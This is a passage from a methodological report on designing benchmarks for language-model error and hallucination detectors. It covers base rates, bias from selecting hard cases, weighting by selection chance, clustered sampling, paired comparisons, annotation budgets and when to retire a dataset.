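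This adjustment assumes that errors of the same type are equally hard to detect whichever model makes them, but AggreFact suggests that they aren't. QAFactEval caught 73% of the CNN/DM summaries whose error was an unsupported addition, and 55% of those that misrepresented something in the article. About 90% of these summaries came from the two older groups of generators, and additions made up 59% of the errors.

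Even if the newest generators had made no additions, reweighting the error types would lower QAFactEval's recall only from 66% to 55%. If its false-alarm rate stayed the same, its balanced accuracy would fall by about five points. It actually fell by almost 19 points, so most of the drop must have come from harder errors within each type, more false alarms, or both.

Builders also need to know the new mix, which means finding and labelling some of the current generator's errors. In a sample of 30 errors, a type that accounts for half of all the generator's errors could easily make up anywhere from a third to two thirds of the sample. Builders can't reweight an error type that is missing from the old data.

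The same people should label the output of both older and newer models. Tang and colleagues found that two of their datasets, XSumFaith and FRANK, had very different mixes of error types for the same summaries. Part of the difference came from converting the labels to a common scheme. If one team labelled the older models' errors and another labelled the newer models', an apparent change in the mix could come entirely from the labelling rules.

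### Adding new outputs and retiring old ones

Running a current model on a benchmark's existing sources takes less work than starting again, because the builders have already removed faulty sources. It also means that old and new generators are compared on the same articles. If people have labelled earlier outputs for the same source, a method such as FaithJudge can use those labels to help judge the new outputs.

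Checking new outputs may still yield few errors. At six minutes per answer, checking one new answer for each of RAGTruth's 2,965 inputs would take about 300 hours. If the error rate was 2%, those answers would contain only about 59 errors. Old sources are also more likely than new ones to be in the training data of both the generator and the detector. New outputs on old sources are therefore best for measuring how errors have changed, and a smaller set with new sources can show whether the results hold on unfamiliar material.

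Tang and colleagues call for "living" benchmarks that builders update as stronger summarisers appear. But removing old outputs can create new problems. Without the 2021 dataset, SHAM-Bench would have 3,987 cases, and RAGTruth's share would rise from 41% to 67%. Detectors trained on RAGTruth would then have a bigger advantage in any score that pools all the cases. The benchmark would also lose machine translation, because all 479 translations come from that dataset.

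Scores from different versions of a dataset aren't directly comparable. Belikova and Rykov argue that benchmarks can be compared only if, among other things, their cases have similar distributions, and updating the generators deliberately changes the distribution. Builders can deal with this by keeping each version available and running a few older detectors on every new one. If the older detectors score ten points lower on the new version, the test has become harder, and a new detector's lower score doesn't mean it is worse than its predecessors. The old portion can remain as a separate test for detecting obvious errors, as long as it no longer counts towards the main score.

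### Where old or small models are still in use

Many organisations run small models because they are cheap or because the data must stay in-house. For these organisations, the errors that matter are those of small models. Bao and colleagues chose the smallest current version from most model families for FaithBench, reasoning that people use affordable models more widely than larger ones.

Suppose a company sends 80% of its requests to a small model that errs 20% of the time, and the rest to a strong model that errs 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, the small model produces 160 wrong ones and the strong model produces four. Choosing a detector tested only on the strong model's errors would make little sense for this company, because about 98% of the errors the detector needs to catch come from the small model.

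A model's age and its strength are separate questions. Qwen3-4b is much newer than the GPT-4 version in RAGTruth, yet it made errors in 87% of the planning problems. A company may use a small model released this year, but few companies are likely to rely on a summariser from 2017. The reasons for testing on small models therefore don't justify keeping every old output in the main score.

Separate scores for each generator would help, because a company that uses Llama 2 needs different figures from one that uses GPT-5.4. Those figures can go out of date when a company changes its model. *AutoHall* (2023) warned that a dataset built from one model's errors may no longer apply after an upgrade. A company that replaces a small model with a strong one should expect fewer errors in total, but its detector may miss a larger share of those that remain.

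## How does choosing hard or error-rich cases change the score?

Raising the share of errors in a test set makes a detector's precision and F1 look better than they will be in use. Picking hard cases usually makes its recall and false-alarm rate look worse. Builders can correct for the higher share of errors with a formula. They can correct for picking hard cases only if every case had some chance of being picked and they know what that chance was.

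### The same detector at two base rates

Suppose a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 outputs. If half of them contain an error, it catches 400 of the 500 wrong outputs and flags 50 of the 500 correct ones. Its precision is 400 out of 450, or 89%. If only 2% contain an error, it catches 16 of the 20 wrong outputs and flags 98 of the 980 correct ones, so its precision is 16 out of 114, or 14%. In general:

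precision = *Rb* / (*Rb* + *A*(1 − *b*))

*R* is recall, *A* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the base rate. F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.24, while balanced accuracy stays at 85%.

A user who ignores prevalence can badly misjudge a detector's precision. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector with an average precision of 95.5% on two pools of data in which most or all cases were positive. On a third pool, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted.

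*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for invented references in papers, reports that GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4% at a base rate of 2%, which means 24 of every 25 flags are false alarms. It adds that the tools rank in the same order at any base rate. That holds for ranking by precision, which at a given base rate depends only on the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate, but not for ranking by F1. Suppose detector A has 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, and detector B has 60% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. A has the higher F1 when half the outputs are wrong (0.86 against 0.74), but B has the higher F1 when 2% are wrong (0.47 against 0.15).

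*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since users seldom know theirs exactly. It also recommends measuring false alarms on the ordinary traffic a system will face, because the precision formula works only if recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in use as in the test.

A detector's recall and false-alarm rate would carry over from the test set to ordinary outputs if builders took a random sample of wrong outputs and a random sample of correct ones. But builders don't know which outputs are wrong until people have checked them, so they select outputs using a stand-in for "probably wrong" or "probably hard". The choice of stand-in can change both rates.

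### Cases on which detectors disagree

For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on existing summaries. They grouped the summaries by passage, with ten in each group, and kept the 115 groups in which the detectors disagreed on at least seven summaries.

This selection pushes the scores of those five detectors towards 50%. When two detectors disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one is right, so if they disagree on every case, their accuracies add up to 100%. Suppose that on 1,000 outputs, detectors A and B are both right 840 times, only A is right 80 times, only B is right 40 times, and both are wrong 40 times. A's accuracy is 92% and B's is 88%. On the 120 disputed outputs, A scores 67% and B 33%. Their balanced accuracies on disputed outputs also add up to 100%, because their accuracies add up to 100% on the wrong outputs and on the correct ones separately.

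When five detectors disagree on a case, between one and four of them are right, so their average accuracy on disputed cases must lie between 20% and 80%, however good they are. Selecting disputed cases also tends to drop the outputs that all the detectors get wrong, like the 40 in the example, so the set can lack the hardest errors.

The table shows balanced accuracy on FaithBench, from Bao and colleagues' original test.

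| Role in the selection | Detectors |
|---|---|
| Took part | GPT-4o 56%, TrueTeacher 54%, HHEM-2.1-Open 51%, True-NLI 51%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 45% |
| Took no part | GPT-4-Turbo 58%, HHEM-2.1 56%, MiniCheck (three versions) 55%, 55% and 51%, GPT-4 53%, HHEM-1 49% |

The arithmetic explains only the first row. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and the other HHEM versions are closely related to detectors that were used to choose the cases, and probably make many of the same mistakes. MiniCheck is less closely related, and it also did little better than guessing, so the cases seem to be hard for other detectors too.

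A detector can still be at a disadvantage when it is used to select the cases. In the example, a third detector that is right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to A's and B's, would score about 80% on the disputed outputs. That is 13 points higher than A, even though A is 12 points better overall.

Results from Tamber and colleagues suggest that the prompt used in the selection is also at a disadvantage. They tested several models with the prompt that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo had used in the selection, and with a prompt from FACTS Grounding. The table gives balanced accuracy on FaithBench and the average for three other datasets (AggreFact, RAGTruth and TofuEval, which consists of meeting summaries).

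| Model judge | Other datasets: selection prompt | Other datasets: FACTS prompt | FaithBench: selection prompt | FaithBench: FACTS prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 80% | 63% | 66% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 77% | 63% | 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 77% | 59% | 67% |

The selection prompt does slightly better than the FACTS prompt on the other datasets but clearly worse on FaithBench, even with the two models that took no part in the selection. The FACTS prompt may simply work better on subtle errors, but someone who chooses a prompt by its FaithBench score could easily pick the wrong one for ordinary summaries.

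In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a related method with 18 models on four labelled datasets. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removed the cases that most of these classifiers got right. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% (guessing gives about 33%).

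All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. FaithBench's method is milder because Bao and colleagues selected cases before anyone had labelled them, so they didn't pick out the cases that one detector got wrong.

Phang and colleagues also found that strong filters kept more of the cases on which annotators had disagreed. Some of these are ambiguous and others may be mislabelled. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a filter keeps 200 cases, including 40 of the mislabelled ones, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 20%.

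### Answers that share few words with the reference

To select cases for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues had a large commercial model answer questions from five datasets and compared each answer with the reference answer using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They kept the questions where the overlap was below 0.1, expecting more errors there, and did not use a detector to choose them. They then had two other models answer the same questions.

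The resulting error rate is 18% for the commercial model, 41% for Gemma-7B and 43% for Mixtral 8x7B. More than four in five of the commercial model's answers were faithful, even though they shared few words with the reference. Length is a likely reason for the low overlap. If the reference is "1863", a correct 40-word answer scores about 0.05 under the usual ROUGE formula.

The filter can also exclude errors whose wording is close to the reference. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932" and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1923", four of the five words match, so the filter drops the question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such subtle errors may be under-represented.

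To check whether their filter favours errors that are easy to detect, Chen and colleagues split the test cases at an overlap of 0.01. Errors made up 37% of the cases below that point and 20% of those above it, which supports the idea that low overlap goes with more errors. The trained classifier's AUROC was 0.775 on the low-overlap group and 0.723 on the high-overlap group. For the consistency check, the figures were 0.791 and 0.772 with Claude, and 0.722 for both groups with GPT-4-mini. They conclude that the filter doesn't favour easily detected errors.

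However, both groups are below the 0.1 cut-off, so the check can't show how detectors would perform on the excluded cases. The two differences found suggest that errors closer to the reference may be slightly harder to detect.

### Tasks that make a strong model fail

For ReaLMistake, Kamoi and colleagues didn't select among outputs but chose tasks that language models were known to find hard, such as following several requirements at once, comparing texts, and spotting small mistakes. GPT-4's error rate was just over 60%, and Llama 2 70B's was about 80%.

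The team removed only 3.8% of the cases, for reasons such as unclear labels, and no detector influenced the choice. Recall and false-alarm rates should therefore be fair estimates for these tasks. But the high base rate makes F1 very misleading, as results for GPT-4's outputs on the evidence-checking task show:

| Detector | F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
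| Llama 2 70B | 0.70 | 83% | 85% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.21 | 12% | 1% | 55% |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported precision and recall, and are approximate because those figures are averages over four prompts. Llama 2 70B had the highest F1 of the 12 models, although it flagged correct outputs about as often as wrong ones. A detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.77. GPT-4's F1 was far below the 0.63 for random guessing in Kamoi and colleagues' comparison, but its few flags were nearly always right.

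### Real conversations

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built AuthenHallu, a dataset intended to represent ordinary use. It contains 400 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats from April to August 2023. Each selected conversation has two exchanges, giving 800 question-answer pairs to judge.

The team kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges and queries of 3 to 156 words, and removed toxic, duplicate or redacted ones, which left about 48,000. A clustering program grouped these by the topic of the first query, and the team dropped the groups that were mostly about writing stories or code. This left 25,600 conversations in 24 groups. They sampled each group in proportion to its size, choosing the conversations nearest its centre.

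Annotators found errors in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31%. Most of the 251 conflicted with known facts (157) or failed to fit the user's request (85). The error rate varied greatly by topic:

| Topic | Answers with an error |
|---|---|
| Maths and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60% |
| Medical and health information | 36% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Professional emails and business writing | 17% |
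| Humour and jokes | 0% |

Each topic has only about 33 answers on average, so these rates are rough. They still show how much the overall base rate depends on what people ask.

Ren and colleagues tested six open models as judges. Qwen-3-32B had the best F1, 0.64, with a recall of 65% and a precision of 63%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Gemma-3-27B caught more errors (72%) but flagged about 28% of the correct answers. Majority votes among three or five models scored lower than Qwen alone, with an F1 of 0.59 to 0.63. If only 2% of the answers were wrong and Qwen's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would be about 7%.

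AuthenHallu covers a narrower range of uses than its source. The limit on query length removes conversations in which someone pastes in a long article and asks for a summary, and choosing conversations near the centre of each group favours typical requests over unusual ones. The answers come from 25 models available in 2023. Vicuna-13B supplied 46% of the 400 conversations, and GPT-4 supplied five. The 31% error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often current models make errors.

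The labels are also uncertain. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations and reached moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.59), while one annotator labelled the other 200.

Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) built *HaluEval-Wild*, a deliberately hard set of real queries, from about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They trained a classifier to find queries like those that had drawn replies such as "I'm sorry, but". From these, they kept only queries on which Alpaca, a weak model, made an error, stopping at 100 for each of five types. Because the queries were chosen for Alpaca's errors, its measured error rate was 99%, while GPT-4-Turbo's was 19%. The dataset tests generators rather than error detectors, and Zhu and colleagues note that it may not reflect everyday use.

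### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

Builders can study hard cases and still estimate performance on ordinary ones if they record each output's chance of selection. An output with a one-in-twenty chance then counts as 20 outputs. For recall, the formula is:

estimated recall = Σ (*f*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ) / Σ (1 / *π*ᵢ)

Both sums run over the wrong outputs in the sample. *π*ᵢ is the chance of selecting output *i*, and *f*ᵢ is 1 if the detector flagged it and 0 if not. The same formula gives the false-alarm rate when the sums run over the correct outputs. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) credits this kind of weighting to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

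Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs and two detectors that disagree on 1,000 of them. People check a random half of the disputed outputs and a random 5% of the rest. The company then uses their labels to test a third detector:

| | Disputed | Undisputed |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Outputs checked | 500 | 450 |
| Chance of selection | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Weight | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs found | 100 | 9 |
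| Wrong outputs flagged by the third detector | 50 | 8 |
| Correct outputs found | 400 | 441 |
| Correct outputs flagged by the third detector | 120 | 9 |

Weighting raises recall from 53% (58 out of 109) to 68%. The weighted figure is (50 × 2 + 8 × 20) / (100 × 2 + 9 × 20) = 260 / 380. Weighting also lowers the estimated false-alarm rate from 15% to 4% and the base rate from 11.5% to 3.8%.

Large weights make the result less stable. The nine undisputed errors carry nearly half the weight in the recall estimate. If the detector had missed one more of them, the estimate would have been 63%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) lists capping the weights as a common way to stabilise such estimates, but a cap brings back some of the bias. Capping the weights at 10 in this example would give a recall of 62%.

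Deliberately selecting cases can reduce the number of labels a test needs. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a second model to help choose which cases to label, then corrected the estimate for that choice. On four text-classification tasks, this method needed only a small number of labels to accurately estimate a 70-billion-parameter model's average loss (how far its predictions are from the labels).

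Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of selection, because their weight would be 1/0 and the sample contains no labels for them. Suppose the company had checked all 1,000 disputed outputs and none of the others, and found 200 errors, of which the third detector caught 100. The company couldn't work out the detector's overall recall from this data. It would be 55% (120 of 220) if the undisputed outputs contained 20 errors and the detector caught them all, but 17% (100 of 600) if they contained 400 errors and it missed them all.

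Several of the datasets above have this gap. FaithBench excluded passages with fewer than seven disputed summaries, and TRIVIA+ excluded questions with an overlap of 0.1 or more. AuthenHallu used a fixed rule, rather than random selection, to exclude conversations far from the centre of their group. Builders can avoid the gap by labelling a small random sample of what the filter rejects. They also need to publish the sampling rule and the number of outputs in each group so that others can calculate the weights.

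### Ranking detectors or predicting their performance

These sets support different conclusions:

| Kind of set | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed cases (FaithBench) | Ranking detectors that took no part in the selection on disputed cases | Recall or precision in ordinary use |
| Low-overlap answers (TRIVIA+) | Ranking detectors on answers worded differently from the reference | Recall on errors close to the reference |
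| Error-prone tasks (ReaLMistake) | Recall and false-alarm rate on those tasks | Performance on other tasks |
| Typical real exchanges (AuthenHallu) | A rough prediction for short English chats with similar models | Performance on long documents or with current models |
| Random sample, or known chances of selection | Performance in use, for the outputs sampled | Close comparisons on rare errors, unless the sample is very large |

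Detectors can rank differently on hard cases than in actual use, even if every label is right. Suppose detector A catches 60% of hard errors and 80% of easy ones, while detector B catches 50% and 95%. A ranks first on a set of hard cases. But if a fifth of the errors in actual use are hard, A catches 76% of all errors and B catches 86%. A catches more only if hard errors make up over 60% of the total, and users can't work out that share from a set that contains only hard cases.

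## How many cases are needed, and how should a fixed budget be divided?

Measuring a recall of 80% to within five points takes about 245 wrong outputs. If 5% of a generator's outputs contain an error, people have to check 4,900 outputs to find that many, which is 490 hours of work at six minutes each. A team with 300 hours can't measure everything that precisely, so it has to decide which questions need only a rough answer.

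### How precise is a measured recall?

Only wrong outputs count towards recall, so checking more correct ones doesn't make it more precise. For *n* independent wrong outputs and a recall of *R*, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*R*(1 − *R*) / *n*)

With 200 wrong outputs and a true recall of 80%, the margin is 5.5 points, so the measured figure will usually fall between about 74% and 86%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculated how many cases different margins require. For recall, these are the numbers of wrong outputs:

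| True recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the margin of error takes up to four times as many cases. The same table applies to the false-alarm rate if the cases counted are correct outputs, which are rarely in short supply.

The simple formula is unreliable when there are few errors. With 30 wrong outputs and a measured recall of 88%, it gives an interval from 76% to almost 100%. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, runs from 72% to 96%. In Anglin's simulations, when there were fewer than 50 cases and performance was high, the simple interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

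### What sharing a source costs

Outputs that share a source are not independent tests of a detector. The design effect measures how much information the sharing loses:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

Here *k* is the number of cases per source and *ρ* is the correlation between cases from the same source. *ρ* is 0 if knowing a case's source doesn't help predict whether the detector will be right, and 1 if the detector gets each source's cases all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

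If the 200 wrong outputs come in groups of ten per source, with a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 outputs then give as much information as about 71 independent ones, and the margin widens from 5.5 points to about 9. Adding more outputs from the same sources soon stops helping, because each source can give at most as much information as 1/*ρ*, or five, independent cases.

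For recall, *k* is the number of wrong outputs per source. If each source has ten outputs and three are wrong, the design effect on recall is about 1.4, rather than the 2.8 you would get by counting all ten. The design effect on the false-alarm rate is larger than 1.4 because that rate is measured on the seven correct outputs.

Measured correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a *ρ* of 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template, but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws of 100 maths problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers provided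 about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Sharing long sources can still pay, because it saves so much reading. A formula from the design of medical trials, described in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, gives the best number of cases per group:

*k* = √((cost per source / cost per case) × (1 − *ρ*) / *ρ*)

With the reading and checking times assumed earlier and a *ρ* of 0.2, the best number for a 250-word source is about one. For a 20,000-word source, it is about four if each output also needs a 20-minute search for missing support. The table shows what 100 hours would buy with such sources and two annotators:

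| Outputs per source | Outputs checked | Worth in independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 68 | 43 |
| 10 | 96 | 34 |

Increasing the outputs per source from four to ten adds 28 outputs in total but provides less information, because the team covers fewer sources. If only recall matters and a quarter of the outputs are wrong, the best number of outputs per source rises to about eight.

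### How FindTheFlaws calculates its intervals

Teams can also estimate the margin without knowing *ρ* by resampling whole groups, as Recchia and colleagues do for FindTheFlaws. In the surgery part, models wrote four arguments about each question and experts labelled every sentence, so each question supplies about 43 sentences. The method draws questions at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original dataset, then calculates the score from all their sentences. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the scores gives the interval.

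The best model identified the error in 82% of the 568 flawed surgery sentences, with an interval from 76% to 88%. If the sentences had been independent, the margin would have been about three points instead of six. The 568 sentences therefore provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, which implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.25. The same calculation gives about 0.05 for the law questions and 0.02 for those on Lojban.

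Leaving out this step makes results look too certain. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

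However, resampling is unreliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one. The law part of FindTheFlaws has only ten questions, so its interval is probably too narrow. Qiu got much better results by estimating *ρ* from other data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For maths problems, this required a pilot with several cases from each of at least 15 sources.

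### Comparing two detectors on the same cases

Many teams only want to know which of two detectors is better. They need fewer cases if both detectors judge the same outputs, because an output that both catch or both miss is no evidence of which is better.

Suppose detectors A and B judge the same 200 wrong outputs. Both catch 130, only A catches 30, only B catches 10, and both miss 30. A's recall is 80% and B's is 70%. If the two figures came from separate samples of 200, the 10-point difference would have a margin of 8.4 points. With the same cases, the margin is:

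1.96 × √((*d* − *δ*²) / *n*)

Here *d* is the share of cases that only one detector catches (0.2) and *δ* is the difference in recall (0.1), so the margin is 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, a team needs about 150 wrong outputs if it tests both detectors on the same ones, and about 290 per detector if it tests them on different ones. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two systems have answered the same questions, and advises publishing the correlation between their scores. Pairing reduces the number of cases needed by more when the detectors make similar mistakes.

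Grouping matters here too, but as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, the relevant *ρ* is the correlation between the differences in the two detectors' scores. A confusing article that makes both detectors fail lowers both scores, so its effect cancels out, but ten summaries of an article that makes only one detector fail could decide the comparison.

The groups should be sources, not levels of difficulty, because a team can keep the mix of difficulty levels the same in every test but can't do that with articles it hasn't seen yet. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* separated five of nine pairs of neighbouring models when it treated questions as independent, and none when it grouped them by difficulty. In a maths test where groups of subject and difficulty seemed to behave like shared sources, Qiu found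 that keeping the mix constant removed the problem.

### More cases or more votes?

With a fixed number of votes, it is usually better to label more cases than to collect more votes on each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many twice. In three collections of conversations labelled for emotion, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that the first extra vote on an item improved predictions of the other votes about three times as much as the second. Spreading votes over more items did better at all 15 budgets tested.

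Those studies measured how stable or predictable the ratings were. A test of detectors also needs correct labels, and adding cases doesn't remove a bias in the labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and an annotator flags 45 of them along with 19 correct ones. Having a second person review only the 64 flagged outputs would add about 6% to the work and remove most of the 19 false flags, but the five missed errors would still be labeled correct.

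For the surgery, law and Lojban questions, Recchia and colleagues put quality first, keeping a sentence only if at least two experts independently agreed on whether it was flawed. Using single judgements would have given them more data.

### A design for 300 hours

The difficult cases in the medical part of FindTheFlaws took clinicians roughly 300 hours. Two clinicians worked on each of 319 questions, and Recchia and colleagues report a median of 29 minutes per question for each clinician. The team set aside 97 questions because neither clinician agreed with the official answer. The remaining 222 include 160 flawed solutions, enough to estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often a model identifies the error.

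Easier cases allow a more varied test. The design below and all its figures are illustrative. It assumes that a current model makes an error in 5% of its short outputs and 25% of its long ones, which contain more claims. Two people check every case, and training the annotators takes extra time.

| Part | Hours | Minutes per case | Cases | Expected wrong outputs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
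| Random sample, fresh short sources | 100 | 6 | 1,000 | 50 | How common are errors and false alarms? |
| Suspected errors, fresh short sources | 80 | 8 | 600 | 160 | Which detector catches more errors? |
| Long sources of 20,000 words | 80 | 80 | 60 | 15 | Does a detector fail on long documents? |
| Planted errors and harmless edits | 40 | 8 | 300 | 150 | Does a detector catch rare but serious errors? |

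The team generates 10,000 outputs, each from a different article published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and checks a random sample of 1,000. This measures the 5% base rate to within 1.4 points and a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about 2 points. Recall is much less certain, with a margin of about 12 points, because the sample contains only 50 wrong outputs.

**Suspected errors.** The team screens all 10,000 outputs with a model judge that isn't one of the detectors under test. Suppose the judge flags 1,500, including 400 of the 500 wrong ones. The team checks 600 flagged outputs that weren't in the random sample. Together, the two samples cover half of the flagged outputs and a tenth of the rest, so each checked output gets a weight of 2 if it was flagged and 10 if it wasn't.

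If a detector catches 160 of the 200 flagged errors and 5 of the 10 that the judge missed, its weighted recall is (160 × 2 + 5 × 10) / (200 × 2 + 10 × 10), or 74%. The margin is about 8 points, because those 10 errors carry a fifth of the weight. Spending the 80 hours on a larger random sample would give a margin of about 9 points, so screening hardly improves the estimate of recall. Screening does yield more errors, 210 instead of 90, which makes comparisons between detectors more precise and shows which types of error are common.

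For long sources, the team checks five outputs for each of 12 reports and counts the time needed to search for missing support. Fifteen errors are too few to estimate recall, but enough to reveal a serious failure. If the cases are independent, a detector whose recall was still 75% would have less than a 2% chance of catching seven or fewer of the 15.

Annotators plant 50 errors of each of three rare types, such as a dose ten times too high, in outputs from the random sample that they have already judged correct. They make harmless edits to another 150 outputs. A recall of 80% on one type would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. These results need a separate score because pooling all four parts would make planted errors 40% of the total.

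The division depends heavily on the assumed error rate, so the team should label the first 100 random outputs before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget. If about 20 are wrong instead of five, the random sample alone will provide about 200 errors, enough to measure recall to within 5.5 percentage points. The 80 hours set aside for suspected errors could then go to long sources, doubling that part of the dataset to 24 reports and 120 outputs.

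### What to record

Other people can reuse and correct a dataset only if they know how its builders made it. The published files should include:

- **The generator's exact version and the date of each output.** Recchia and colleagues give version names such as gpt-4-0314. Chen and colleagues couldn't name one of the three generators in TRIVIA+ for legal reasons, so readers can't look up its knowledge cutoff or compare it with its successors.
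- **The publication date of each source and a source number for every case.** The dates help others judge contamination, and the numbers let them resample whole groups. Miller suggests printing the number of groups next to the number of questions.
- **The selection rule.** This covers each case's chance of selection, the number of outputs the team rejected, and any detector it used for screening.
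- **Every vote, not just the final label.** Belikova and Rykov could measure how much annotators disagree about the boundaries of an error only because the dataset they used had kept each person's markings.
- **The origin of each error and the unit of labelling.** Users need to know whether an error is natural, elicited or planted, and whether the label applies to a phrase, a sentence or the whole output.
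- **What the annotators knew, and how long they took.** Partway through the work on FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while the others' barely changed.
- **The size of the held-back portion and how the team chose it.** A random half of the short sources, with all their outputs, would work for this design. The 12 long reports are too few to split.

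### When to retire the dataset

The team should publish a retirement rule with the dataset, before anyone has an interest in keeping a favourable score. One workable rule is to review the dataset every six months and drop it from the main rankings if any of these conditions holds:

- The best detectors match the labels as often as a new group of experts does. When Recchia and colleagues had three more clinicians judge some of the surgery sentences, their majority verdict matched the labels 91% of the time. Above that level, a higher score may just mean that a detector shares the original annotators' mistakes.
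- A detector does better on the public half than on the held-back half by more than chance allows. With 105 wrong outputs in each half, a gap in recall would have to exceed about 11 points.
- Recall on a small new sample from a current generator is clearly lower than on the dataset.

The first condition can arise quickly. In March 2025, Recchia and colleagues reported that the Lojban questions were the only part of FindTheFlaws on which every leading model still did much worse than the experts. The final version, published in 2026, included results for o3, which identified 87% of the Lojban errors, the same as the experts. They argue that such datasets remain useful for testing whether a method of supervision helps weaker judges, human or model, to check the work of stronger models.
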